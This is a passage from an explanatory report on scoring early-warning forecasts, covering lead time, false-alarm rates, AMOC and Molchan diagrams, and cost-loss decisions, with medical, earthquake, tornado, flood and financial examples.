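The model's false alerts were 22% over the smallest budget and 18% under the largest, because its scores had a different distribution in the later data. Singh trained this model on a small sample with extra weight on the rare events, and another on all the data. At a budget of 0.5 false alerts per stock per year, the model trained on all the data caught more episodes, 15.3% compared with 11.5%, but it gave 1.16 false alerts, more than twice its budget. When the small-sample model gave 1.03 false alerts per stock per year, it caught 24.1% of episodes. A fair comparison of forecasts therefore uses the false-alarm rates they actually had.

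Reporting false alerts per stock can obscure how many there are in total. Across 350 stocks, one false alert per stock per year is more than one every trading day. About 0.7% of the stock-days in the study fell within the ten days before an episode, which implies roughly 60 episodes a year across all the stocks. The model would catch about 15 of them at the middle budget, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

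The lead times are also less impressive than they seem, because most of the measured lead time came from the choice of horizon. An alert counted if it came one to ten trading days before an episode, and an alert placed at random in those ten days would have an average lead of 5.5 days. When Singh lengthened the horizon to 20 days, the median leads of the small-sample model rose to between 8.6 and 10.6 days, compared with an average of 10.5 for a random alert. The hit rate at each minimum lead would be more informative than the median lead.

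A maximum lead time can mislead for the same reason. In *Development of continuous warning system for timely prediction of septic shock*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) report that their system warned of 94% of shocks, with four false alarms for every true one and "a maximum lead time of 8 hours". Alarms counted from eight hours before a shock until shortly before it, so the 94% is the share of shocks with some warning in the last eight hours, not the share with eight hours' notice. Kim and colleagues also varied the earliest and latest times that counted, and a hospital could do the same to find the hit rate for the notice it needs.

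### Activity monitoring curves

Hospitals, banks and health departments sometimes have to respond to an event that has already begun, so it is useful to measure how quickly the alarm follows. Provost's 2001 talk *Activity Monitoring* gives an example from telephone fraud. A customer in New York normally calls from areas such as Brooklyn and the Bronx. Early one morning, somebody starts using the account from Boston, making three calls in about five minutes and two more the following evening. An alarm after the first call could prevent the other four, and an alarm after the fourth could prevent only one, but both would count as hits on a ROC curve.

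In *Activity Monitoring*, Fawcett and Provost (1999) proposed the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. The vertical axis is the average time from the start of the event to the first alarm, and the horizontal axis is the rate of false alarms. Each threshold gives one point, and lower curves are better. For a forecast made before the event, the vertical axis can show lead time instead, in which case higher curves are better. The CUSUM formula for quickest change detection describes a curve of this kind, with delay growing as the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

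Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues used an AMOC curve in *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* (2020) to test a program that looks for new respiratory diseases in emergency-department records from Salt Lake County, Utah. New diseases are rare, so they used 15 outbreaks of known ones, such as influenza, and ran the program each time without a model of that disease. For every threshold, they averaged the number of false alarms and the days to detection over the 15 outbreaks.

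An alarm before the outbreak began counted as a false alarm but set the days to detection to zero. The program started its search on 1 September, and under the study's definition no outbreak could start before October. A forecaster could exploit this by sounding an alarm only on 1 September each year, which would give one false alarm a year and a detection time of zero days without using any patient data. The remedy is to measure the time between the start of the outbreak and the first alarm after it or, for a forecast, the first alarm within a set period before it.

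The curve also depends on the start date used for each outbreak. Aronis and colleagues dated each outbreak from a sustained rise in positive laboratory tests, and they point out that the curves can be used to compare methods only if every method uses the same dates.

A program that does better in a fair comparison may still do worse on the events that matter most. When the researchers made the program concentrate on the 30% of patients with the most unusual symptoms, it detected the 15 outbreaks sooner at almost every false-alarm level. But this version missed a real outbreak of enterovirus D68 in September 2014, which the original had detected nine days before US health authorities confirmed the virus in Utah.

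Missed events need a rule too, because they have no detection time. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* counts every missed outbreak as detected after 28 days. If a system detects eight of ten outbreaks after an average of five days, its adjusted average is (8 × 5 + 2 × 28) ÷ 10 = 9.6 days. If each miss counted as 60 days instead, the average would be 16. Because this choice determines how much a miss matters compared with a delay, it is safer to plot the average delay for detected outbreaks alone and give the hit rate beside each point.

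Either axis can use a different unit. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* plots the delay against the daily rate of false alerts and against the yearly caseload. The caseload is closer to what a health department with few staff needs to know. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* measures delay partly by the share of an outbreak's cases that had occurred by the first alarm. A five-day delay is much more serious in an outbreak that doubles every two days than in one that lasts all winter.

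An AMOC curve needs a record of how each event develops, which researchers often have to simulate. *Spatial cluster detection using dynamic programming* avoids AMOC curves because simulated outbreaks bring in assumptions about how a disease spreads. Instead, it uses ROC curves in which each day counts separately, whether it falls early or late in the outbreak. That is reasonable for testing how well a method recognizes an outbreak from a single day's map, but the AUC can't show whether the method would recognize an outbreak early.

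### ROC curves with time as a third axis

The ROC curves recommended for sepsis alarms, one for each lead time, can be combined into a three-dimensional plot. Placing them one behind another forms a surface whose height is the hit rate, with the false-alarm rate along one horizontal axis and the lead time along the other.

Medical researchers use several definitions of "time" here. *Time-Dependent ROC Curve Analysis* tests whether a blood marker can predict which breast cancer patients will develop fibrosis, a kind of scarring, after radiotherapy. For any threshold and any time t:

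hit rate at t = share above the threshold, among patients who develop fibrosis by t

false-alarm rate at t = share above the threshold, among patients still free of fibrosis at t

A patient who develops fibrosis after two years is therefore a non-event on the one-year curve and an event on the three-year curve. The three-year curve mixes patients who had a few months' notice with patients who had almost three years', so t is a forecast horizon, not a lead time. *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* describes an alternative that keeps different lead times separate. It uses "incident cases and current controls", comparing people whose event comes at time t with people who are still free of it then.

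The surface is easier to read as a table. This one extends the invented sepsis example from earlier to two more false-alarm rates.

| Lead time | Hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20% | 59% | 84% |
| 6 hours | 9% | 39% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 3% | 22% | 49% |

Each row is part of a ROC curve, and each column shows how much the hit rate falls as the warning comes earlier, with the false-alarm rate held fixed. The table also shows that to keep the hit rate at 59% while moving from two hours' notice to six, the hospital would have to let the false-alarm rate rise from 10% to about 22%.

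The volume under the surface would be a poor summary because, like a pooled AUC, it depends on how many short lead times the analyst includes.

### Time under alarm and the Molchan diagram

A forecaster can meet a budget that counts alarm episodes by keeping alarms on for a long time. A single earthquake alarm that covers all of California for thirty years will catch every earthquake there in that time, with no false alarms.

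The Molchan diagram, which comes from earthquake prediction, closes this loophole by measuring how long the alarm is on. Its vertical axis is the miss rate and its horizontal axis is the share of time under alarm. A forecaster who never gives an alarm misses every earthquake and is in the top left corner, while one whose alarm is always on misses none and is in the bottom right. Good forecasts are near the bottom left.

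Long alarms catch events by luck. If a lottery switches the alarm on for 30% of the time, each earthquake has a 30% chance of arriving while it is on. On average the alarm catches 30% of earthquakes and misses 70%, so the miss rate and the share of time under alarm add up to one. All random alarms lie on this diagonal. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, therefore measure a forecast against a random alarm of the same total length:

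skill = hit rate − share of time under alarm

This is the share of events caught beyond what luck would explain. It is 0 for random alarms and approaches 1 for perfect ones.

The diagram closely resembles a ROC curve turned upside down, but its horizontal axis, time under alarm, includes correct alarms as well as false ones. In Finley's tornado forecasts, 3.6% of all occasions had an alarm and the false-alarm rate was 2.6%. For a given hit rate and false-alarm rate, this difference shrinks as the event becomes rarer.

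California's earthquake record shows why the baseline matters. In *Space-Time Clustering and Correlations of Major Earthquakes*, Holliday, Rundle and colleagues looked back at earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more between 1960 and early 2006. They marked the periods when recent changes in small earthquakes predicted the locations of later ones less well than the long-term average did. In both halves of the state, these periods coincided with seven of the eight groups of major earthquakes.

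| | Northern California | Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time marked | 36.8% | 19% |
| Groups of earthquakes caught | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Expected by luck | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Hit rate minus share of time | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Chance of at least seven by luck | 0.50% | 0.006% |

The hit rate is 88% in both regions, but it is stronger evidence of skill in the south, where the marked periods covered about half as much time. The last row comes from the binomial distribution. Holliday, Rundle and colleagues give slightly lower figures, 0.46% and 0.0058%, which match the chance of exactly seven hits rather than seven or more.

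However, the researchers identified these periods after the earthquakes had happened, so the periods weren't forecasts. They counted an earthquake as a match even if it came right at the start or end of a marked period, but an alarm that begins with the earthquake gives no warning. Counting both ends also raises the probability of a chance match above the share of time the marked periods cover.

*A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) uses the same kind of calculation to decide how many hits are enough. With ten earthquakes and an alarm on 30% of the time, a random alarm catches at least five about 15% of the time and at least six about 5% of the time, so a forecaster would need six hits to show skill at the usual 5% level. The calculation assumes that the earthquakes are independent, so a main shock and its aftershocks have to count as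 one event.

Some researchers divide the hit rate by the share of time under alarm instead of subtracting that share from it. This ratio, called the probability gain, equals precision divided by the base rate. *ANADEF* (2026), which tests an earthquake alarm, warns that the gain can become extremely large when the alarm is rarely on and there are few events. Suppose there are ten earthquakes. One forecast catches one of them with an alarm that is on 0.1% of the time, and another catches eight with an alarm that is on 20% of the time. The first has a gain of 100 because of a single earthquake, while the second has a gain of only 4. Subtraction gives scores of 0.10 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

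An earthquake alarm usually covers an area as well as a period, so a forecaster can also appear skillful by choosing an area where earthquakes are already common. Suppose 80% of a country's earthquakes happen along a fault zone that makes up 10% of its area. A permanent alarm for the zone would have an apparent skill of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, even though the forecaster has only pointed to a known fault. Molchan and Keilis-Borok avoid this by weighting each area by its usual share of earthquakes. The zone then counts as 80% of the total, and the skill is zero. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes both the weighted and unweighted versions of the horizontal axis, so a reader has to check which one an author used.

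Random alarms are a weak baseline if events come at fairly regular intervals. *Aperiodicity in one-way Markov cycles and repeat times of large earthquakes* (2011) describes a simple rule that does better, in which the alarm starts a fixed time after the last earthquake and stays on until the next. Suppose the gaps between earthquakes on a fault are equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 years, and the alarm starts after 90. It misses the earthquakes that come after 80 years and catches the rest, so its hit rate is 67%. In an average set of three gaps, it is on for 0, 10 and 30 years out of 300, or 13% of the time. Its skill, the hit rate minus the fraction of time the alarm is on, is therefore 0.53, even though the rule uses no physical measurements of the fault.

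Real earthquakes are less regular. Molchan and Keilis-Borok calculate that the best rule based only on the time since the last earthquake would have a skill of about 0.32 if the standard deviation of the gaps were half their average, and about 0.15 if it were three quarters. For segments of the San Andreas Fault, they put this ratio at about 0.6. A forecast based on instruments should beat both this rule and a random alarm.

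Researchers who forecast epileptic seizures call the same measure "time in warning". If a patient's device shows a warning for six hours a day, it will catch about a quarter of the seizures by chance. Time in warning also reflects the burden on patients, who may avoid driving or swimming until the warning ends.

In *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting*, Yang, Truong and colleagues (2022) adapted a forecasting model to each of ten patients. On average, sensitivity improved by 14.3% and false alarms fell by 19.6%. Those two figures don't determine the time in warning, because a device can give fewer alarms that each last longer. A forecast based only on the time and date is also a useful baseline. Yang and colleagues cite an observation from 1939 that some patients have seizures at certain times of day and others in monthly cycles. A device that gave a warning at a patient's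 usual hours could therefore beat a random one without measuring brain activity.

They also define a minimum lead that leaves time for treatment. If the device's alarms have to meet this minimum, the random alarms should too. Otherwise, random alarms count as hits even when they come too late.

A Molchan diagram doesn't show lead time by itself, because an earthquake on the first day of an alarm and one ten years into it both count as hits. It also doesn't show how often the alarm switches on and off. Alarms covering 10% of the year could be one block of five weeks or hundreds of short periods. Molchan and Keilis-Borok discuss adding a penalty for each switch, so that forecasters don't try the public's patience. A simpler remedy is to report the number of alarms and the hit rate at each minimum lead time beside the diagram.

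### Single scores that reward early warnings

Many forecasts are easier to rank when hits, lead time and false alarms are combined into one number. The usual method gives points for each correct alarm according to its timing and subtracts points for false alarms and misses. Provost sets up the general problem this way, with a benefit for each hit that depends on when the alarm comes. In telephone fraud, the benefit could be the money an alarm saves, but in medicine somebody has to decide how many points an extra hour of warning is worth.

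The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public contest to predict sepsis from intensive-care records, used a score of this kind. Every hour, each entrant's program output either an alarm or no alarm for each patient.

| Patient | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |
| 12 to 6 hours before | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 6 hours before to 3 hours after | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 0 to −2 |
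| Never develops sepsis | −0.05 | 0 |

The organizers added up the points and rescaled the total so that a program that never gave an alarm scored 0 and the best possible program scored 1.

The weights penalize false alarms lightly compared with missed sepsis. Before rescaling, a program that gives an alarm every hour from 12 hours before sepsis until 3 hours after it earns 7.5 points for that patient, while one that never gives an alarm loses 10. The 17.5-point difference equals the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms, so catching one such patient outweighs two weeks of continuous false alarms for another.

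The score also weighs lead time against false alarms. If the alarm starts only 6 hours before sepsis, the program gets 5 points instead of 7.5. Six extra hours of notice therefore offset 50 hours of false alarms. The score is the same whether those are 50 hours for one patient or one hour each for 50 patients, but a nurse would probably find the second far more disruptive.

None of these weights is wrong, and publishing them in advance gives all the entrants the same target. But the program with the highest score may not be the best choice for a hospital that values an hour's notice differently. Two programs can also get the same score when one warns later but raises fewer false alarms. Other combined measures have the same limitation, including the AUC in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, which weights each point on the ROC curve by timeliness.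 Readers can apply their own weights only if the author also reports the hits, false alarms and lead times separately.

### A model results table

The table below reports hits, lead time and false alarms for an invented flood-warning system. It covers 60 river gauges for five years, or 300 gauge-years, during which there were 120 floods. The forecasters were allowed one false alarm per gauge per year and used data from earlier years to set the alarm threshold. Each alarm lasts 24 hours and is false if no flood begins in that time.

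| Minimum lead | Hit rate | False alarms per gauge per year | Precision | Number of floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 80% (96 floods) | 0.93 | 26% | 120 |
| 2 hours | 70% (84) | 0.93 | 22% | 120 |
| 6 hours | 45% (54) | 0.93 | 14% | 120 |
| 12 hours | 20% (24) | 0.93 | 6% | 120 |

Of the 376 alarms, 280 were false. The false-alarm column stays the same because a late alarm is still followed by a flood. Precision falls because it is the share of all alarms that came at least the minimum lead time before a flood. If the forecasters had counted late alarms as false, the rate in the six-hour row would be 1.07, slightly over the budget, so the rule for counting late alarms has to appear with the table.

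The report should also give the share of time under alarm and the uncertainty in the hit rate. The gauges were under alarm for 0.3% of the time, so random alarms of the same total length would have caught less than one flood on average. With 120 independent floods, the hit rate of 45% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, or more if the same storms flooded several rivers.

The third row applies to a hospital that needs six hours to move its patients. It would get enough notice of fewer than half the floods, and only about one alarm in seven would correctly warn of a flood at least six hours ahead.

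## Choosing the lead time and the threshold by their costs

In the flood example, about 14% of the alarms come at least six hours before a flood. A hospital manager can't decide from that figure alone whether to move the patients when an alarm sounds. The decision also depends on what the move costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that moving the patients costs $100,000 whether or not the river floods, and that moving them in time averts a loss of $1 million. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

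probability of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss averted

For this hospital, the ratio is 10%. Since 14% of alarms give enough notice of a real flood, moving the patients every time gains an average of about $44,000 per alarm. If the move took twelve hours instead of six, only 6% of alarms would come early enough, and the hospital would lose an average of about $36,000 per alarm.

The 14% is an average over strong and weak alarms, and an alarm just above the threshold has a lower chance of being right. The best threshold is therefore where a borderline alarm has a 10% chance of being right. Raising it would leave out some alarms that are worth acting on, and lowering it would add some that aren't.

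The same rule can test a finished record. Weigel, Detman and colleagues (2006), in *Decision theory and the analysis of rare event space weather forecasts*, calculate the value of acting on every alarm as:

value = benefit of a hit × hits − cost of a false alarm × false alarms

The benefit of a hit is the loss averted minus the cost of acting. Finley's tornado forecasts had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so acting on all of them would have been worthwhile for anyone who gained at least 2.6 times as much from a hit as they lost from a false alarm.

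### The best point on a ROC curve

Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few hits and a few false alarms. It is worth doing as long as the extra hits are worth more than the extra false alarms cost. The best operating point is where the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is:

slope = (non-events ÷ events) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ benefit of a hit)

ROC curves are usually steep on the left and flatten toward the right. When events are rare and false alarms are expensive, the best point is on the steep part of the curve, far to the left, where alarms are few. The more valuable a hit is, the further right the best point moves.

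The table applies this to the day-ahead forecasts from the earlier two-distribution example, with 100 events, 9,900 non-events and a separation of 1. A false alarm costs 1.

| Benefit of a hit | Slope | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 2.79 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 69% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | −1.81 | 99.8% | 97% |

In the first row the forecaster almost never gives an alarm, and in the last row the forecaster almost always does. A forecast this weak is useful mainly to people between those extremes. Everyone else would do nearly as well by ignoring it and either never acting or always acting.

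### Comparing an early warning with a late one

The separation in that example grows to 2 when the forecast is made an hour ahead, but the shorter notice makes a hit less valuable. Suppose a hit is worth 100 with a day's notice and 50 with an hour's, and a false alarm subtracts 1 in both cases. The table compares the two lead times, first with the thresholds from the earlier example and then with the best threshold for each.

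| Thresholds | Day ahead | Hour ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2.0 and 2.33) | 15.9 hits, 225 false alarms, value 1,360 | 37.1 hits, 99 false alarms, value 1,760 |
| Best for each (0.49 and 1.34) | 69.5 hits, 3,090 false alarms, value 3,860 | 74.5 hits, 890 false alarms, value 2,830 |

Waiting looks better with the original thresholds, but warning a day ahead is much better with the best thresholds. For waiting to be better, a late hit must be worth more than about 39 with the original thresholds and more than about 63 with the best ones.

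The original thresholds were too strict for these costs, especially a day ahead. At a threshold of 2.0, a borderline day-ahead alarm has a 4.3% chance of being right, but an alarm is worth raising even when that chance is only 1%. The strict thresholds waste 65% of the day-ahead forecast's potential value and 38% of the hour-ahead forecast's. Comparing lead times without first resetting the threshold for each one may therefore only show which forecast had the more suitable threshold.

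A limit on false alarms changes the comparison again. If users will accept no more than 225 false alarms, the day-ahead forecast can get at most 16 hits, while the hour-ahead forecast can get 50. Waiting for the hour-ahead forecast is then better if a late hit is worth more than about 32.

The cost of a false alarm may also depend on the lead time, because a town that shuts down a day ahead loses more than one that shuts down for an hour. If each early false alarm costs 2 instead of 1, the break-even value of a late hit falls from 63 to about 37, even with the best thresholds.

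### What longer notice is worth

These results depend heavily on how much more an early hit is worth than a late one, and few studies have measured that. In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2008) examined how US tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2002 varied with warning lead time. At some lead times, warnings reduced injuries by more than 40%. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times they were higher than with no warning.

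The second part of that result is weak because it depends on five deadly tornadoes. Only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, so a few disasters can determine the estimate. Simmons told Live Science that people conclude extra warning doesn't help when they look at the result "on the surface". The data support a benefit from the first 15 minutes but leave the value of further minutes uncertain. Forecasters also don't assign lead times at random, so tornadoes with long warnings may differ from the others in ways the analysis missed.

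People may also respond differently to a longer warning. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, asked people in tornado-prone states what they would do if they heard a tornado warning at home at 7 p.m. 55% said they would take shelter at home or nearby after a standard warning, but only 41% said so when given 40 minutes' notice. With the longer notice, more people said they would look for further information or drive somewhere else.

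Whether that is an improvement depends on the home. Someone in a mobile home may have no safe place to shelter, and 40 minutes is enough time to leave. Someone in a solid house gains little from leaving and has to remember to take shelter later. These answers are about an imagined warning, so people may act differently in a real one.

Asking people how much notice they want is a less direct guide to its value. *A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast*, by Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues, studied preferred lead times in anticipation of systems like Warn-on-Forecast. A conference version, *A social perspective of warn on forecast* (2010), surveyed 136 visitors to the National Weather Center, who may be more interested in the weather than most people. A preference for more notice also doesn't show that people would be safer with it.

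### What false alarms cost

The cost-loss rule includes only the immediate burden of a false alarm, such as an hour spent in a shelter. If false alarms also make people ignore later warnings, they reduce the value of future hits.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect by comparing casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. They tried to control for other influences on casualties. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

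They also found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to get more hits, or by giving up hits to get fewer false alarms. If that still held in 2012, when forecasters apparently raised their threshold for tornado warnings, the change may have had little effect on the number of deaths.

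This design doesn't observe anyone ignoring a warning, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, call its evidence indirect. Within a month of severe weather, they asked people what they had done. A county's false-alarm ratio helped to predict whether people took protective action, which supports the false alarm effect. But it didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. If people can't tell that their county has many false alarms, it is hard to see how those alarms would change their behavior, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible.

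A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found evidence against the effect in four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it.

This is weak evidence that false alarms are harmless. Lim and colleagues calculated each county's ratio from five years of warnings, and about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A county with only two or three warnings can easily reach 100% by chance, and such noise makes a real effect harder to detect. The surveys also covered only one region, where false-alarm ratios averaged almost 90%, so they can't show how people would respond if the ratio fell to 50%.

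The evidence is therefore mixed, and forecasters can't put a reliable number on the loss of trust, but they can still check how much a decision depends on it. In the worked example, the best day-ahead threshold gave 3,090 false alarms for 69 hits. If half the people ignored the day-ahead warnings, the benefits and costs would both halve, and the value would drop from 3,860 to 1,930. If people still responded to hour-ahead warnings, it would then be better to wait and warn an hour ahead, which has a value of 2,830.

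Explaining false alarms may limit how much they weaken later warnings. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that a high false-alarm ratio makes warnings less effective over time, but that openness from agencies can reduce skepticism and increase trust.

### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake warnings have some of the shortest lead times of any public alarm. Sensors detect an earthquake near its source, and the system sends an alert that can arrive before the strongest shaking, which usually travels at about 3.5 kilometers per second. Most systems first estimate the magnitude and then calculate how hard the ground will shake at each user's location.

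Early warning is difficult because a large earthquake takes time to become large. The fault may go on breaking for many seconds, and the first moments of a big earthquake look much like those of a small one. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the earliest time at which an ideal system, with no computing or communication delays, could forecast a given level of shaking. They measure shaking as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Light shaking is about 2% of *g* and very strong shaking about 20%. The last two columns of the table follow from the speed of the waves.

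| Alert for shaking of at least | Distance | Earliest alert | Strong shaking arrives | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of *g* | 25 km | 0.5 seconds | 7 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 2% of *g* | 100 km | 4 seconds | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10% of *g* | 65 km | 18 seconds | 19 seconds | Under 1 second |

At 65 kilometers, only an earthquake of about magnitude 8 would be expected to cause shaking of 10% of *g*, and the system needs 18 seconds to recognize one, by which time the shaking has almost arrived. If a user at the same distance asked for alerts at 2% of *g*, the alert could come within 4 seconds and leave more than 14 seconds to take cover, but the user would also get many alerts for earthquakes that never cause more than light shaking.

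A lower threshold doesn't help everywhere. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023, using three alert thresholds. Very close to the epicenter, the alerts arrived at almost the same time with all three.

Better use of early evidence can also help. The earthquake warning method used for Japan's Shinkansen bullet trains tended to underestimate magnitude in the first seconds. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* describes a correction that reduced missed warnings by about 21% in the study's data and made many alerts faster.

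**How tolerant should a user be?** Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, set aside the problem of timing and assumed that the system knows the final magnitude and location at once. It still makes many errors, because actual shaking often differs from the predicted level by a factor of two. They calculated how much of the preventable damage a user would save after paying for every response to an alert. In this report's terms, their formula is:

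saving = hit rate × [1 − cost of acting ÷ (precision × damage prevented)]

The table covers users who suffer damage when shaking exceeds 20% of *g*. The last three columns apply the formula to users whose damage costs 100, 5 or 2 times as much as acting. The hit rate in the last row is calculated from the published saving of 80%.

| Alert if the chance of damage is at least | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Saving, 100 times | Saving, 5 times | Saving, 2 times |
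|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

Sending an alert only when damage is more likely than not catches just 28% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that shook the ground harder than expected. Someone who only has to get under a desk should therefore use an alert threshold of 5% or lower, even though about four in five alerts will be false.

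In one of Minson and colleagues' examples, by contrast, a printing company can spend $200 on shutting down its presses to prevent a $1,000 jam, so the damage is 5 times the cost of acting. Even a perfect system would save the company only 80% of its losses from jams, because it would still pay for each shutdown. If its presses jammed at 20% of *g*, the best of the four thresholds would save 24%. For users in the last column, the two lowest thresholds would be worse than having no system.

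The calculation assumes that every alert arrives in time, which is a safer assumption at low thresholds, where alerts come sooner. It also assumes that people keep responding after many false alerts. This is less certain, for the same reasons as with tornadoes, although Minson and colleagues suggest that false alerts could serve as drills.

### Banking crises and space weather

Economists often can't put a price on a missed banking crisis or a false alarm, so they ask how much a policymaker cares about each. Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, compared methods of predicting crises in 15 European countries, using this measure of loss:

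loss = μ × miss rate × base rate + (1 − μ) × false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

The weight μ runs from 0 to 1, and higher values count misses more heavily. They set it at 0.8, which makes a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. By the cost-loss rule, a policymaker with this weight should act when the probability of a crisis is above 20%.

They then compare the model's loss with the loss from always signaling a crisis or from never signaling one, whichever is lower. Suppose 10% of quarters come before a crisis, and a model has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

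| Weight on misses (μ) | Loss from the best policy without a model | Loss with the model | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.060 | −20% |

The model makes the same errors for both policymakers, but it is useful to the first and worse than useless to the second. A high AUC wouldn't reveal this difference, so readers need to know the weight to interpret a claim that a crisis model is useful.

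Holopainen and Sarlin apply the weight to each quarter and count a signal as correct if it comes 5 to 12 quarters before a crisis. Missing a crisis completely therefore means missing eight quarters, which counts as much as 32 quarters, or eight years, of false alarms. All eight quarters have the same weight, so a signal three years ahead counts the same as one 15 months ahead. Holopainen and Sarlin leave out the last four quarters before each crisis, so signals in that year don't affect a model's score.

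Operators of satellites and power grids can estimate their costs more easily, but those costs vary with the operator and the size of the solar disturbance. Weigel and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters publish hits, misses and false alarms for several event sizes and several warning spans (how long each alert lasts), so that users can apply their own costs. The two examples in their paper vary the event size but not the warning span.

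In one example, a jump in solar wind speed triggered an alert that high-energy electrons, which can damage satellites, would rise above a critical level within three days. The best critical level to forecast was 0.17 on the study's scale for coming closest to the value of a perfect forecast, but 0.10 for saving the operator the most money. If a forecaster published only the first measure, the operator could choose the wrong level.

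The length of the warning span also matters. In an invented example, a forecaster issues 60 alerts, and a damaging event follows 15 of them within one day and 30 within three days. A satellite operator can switch off sensitive equipment at a cost of 1 unit per day.

| Loss averted per event | Value if each alert lasts one day | Value if each alert lasts three days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | 180 |

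The longer alert catches twice as many events but costs three times as much. It is better only for operators who avert a loss of more than 8 per event.

### Acting now, waiting, or acting in stages

The cost-loss rule assumes a single chance to act. If another forecast will follow, acting now may be a mistake even when the probability exceeds the rule's threshold.

Suppose an outdoor concert is planned for Saturday, and a storm would cost the organizer 100. Canceling on Thursday costs 10, and Thursday's forecast gives a 20% chance of a storm. Under the rule, the organizer should cancel, because 20% is more than 10 ÷ 100. Friday's forecast will be more informative, with a one-in-five chance of putting the probability of a storm at 80% and a four-in-five chance of putting it at 5%.

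If canceling on Friday costs 20, the organizer who waits will cancel only if the forecast is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening. If the forecast is good, the event goes ahead with a 5% chance of losing 100. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 8, which is less than the cost of canceling on Thursday, so it is better to wait. If canceling on Friday costs 40, waiting costs 12 on average and it is better to cancel on Thursday.

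The benefit of waiting depends on how much the forecast may change. If Friday's probability were equally likely to be 15% or 25%, the organizer would learn little from the new forecast. Even if canceling on Friday cost 20, waiting would then cost 17.5 on average. An organizer therefore needs to know both the current probability and how much such forecasts usually change from one day to the next.

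A third option is often to take a cheap step early and leave the expensive one until later. Suppose a town has 20 floods over several years. A day ahead, forecasters issue 100 alerts, which catch 18 of the floods. Three hours ahead, they can narrow these down to 25 warnings, which catch 16. An evacuation costs 20 and averts a loss of 200 if it finishes in time. Three hours is long enough only if buses and drivers are already standing by, which costs 1 per alert. Without them, an evacuation started three hours ahead averts only half the loss.

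| Plan | Cost of acting | Loss averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate a day ahead | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 18 × 200 = 3,600 | 1,600 |
| Evacuate three hours ahead, with no standby | 25 × 20 = 500 | 16 × 100 = 1,600 | 1,100 |
| Stand by a day ahead, then evacuate three hours ahead | 100 + 500 = 600 | 16 × 200 = 3,200 | 2,600 |

The staged plan works because each decision has its own threshold. Standing by costs little, so it makes sense to do it on weak evidence and to wait for better evidence before evacuating. Raising the threshold for day-ahead evacuations might improve the first plan. But to match the staged plan while still catching 16 floods, the forecasters would have to limit themselves to 30 evacuations, which would require day-ahead forecasts almost as precise as their three-hour ones.

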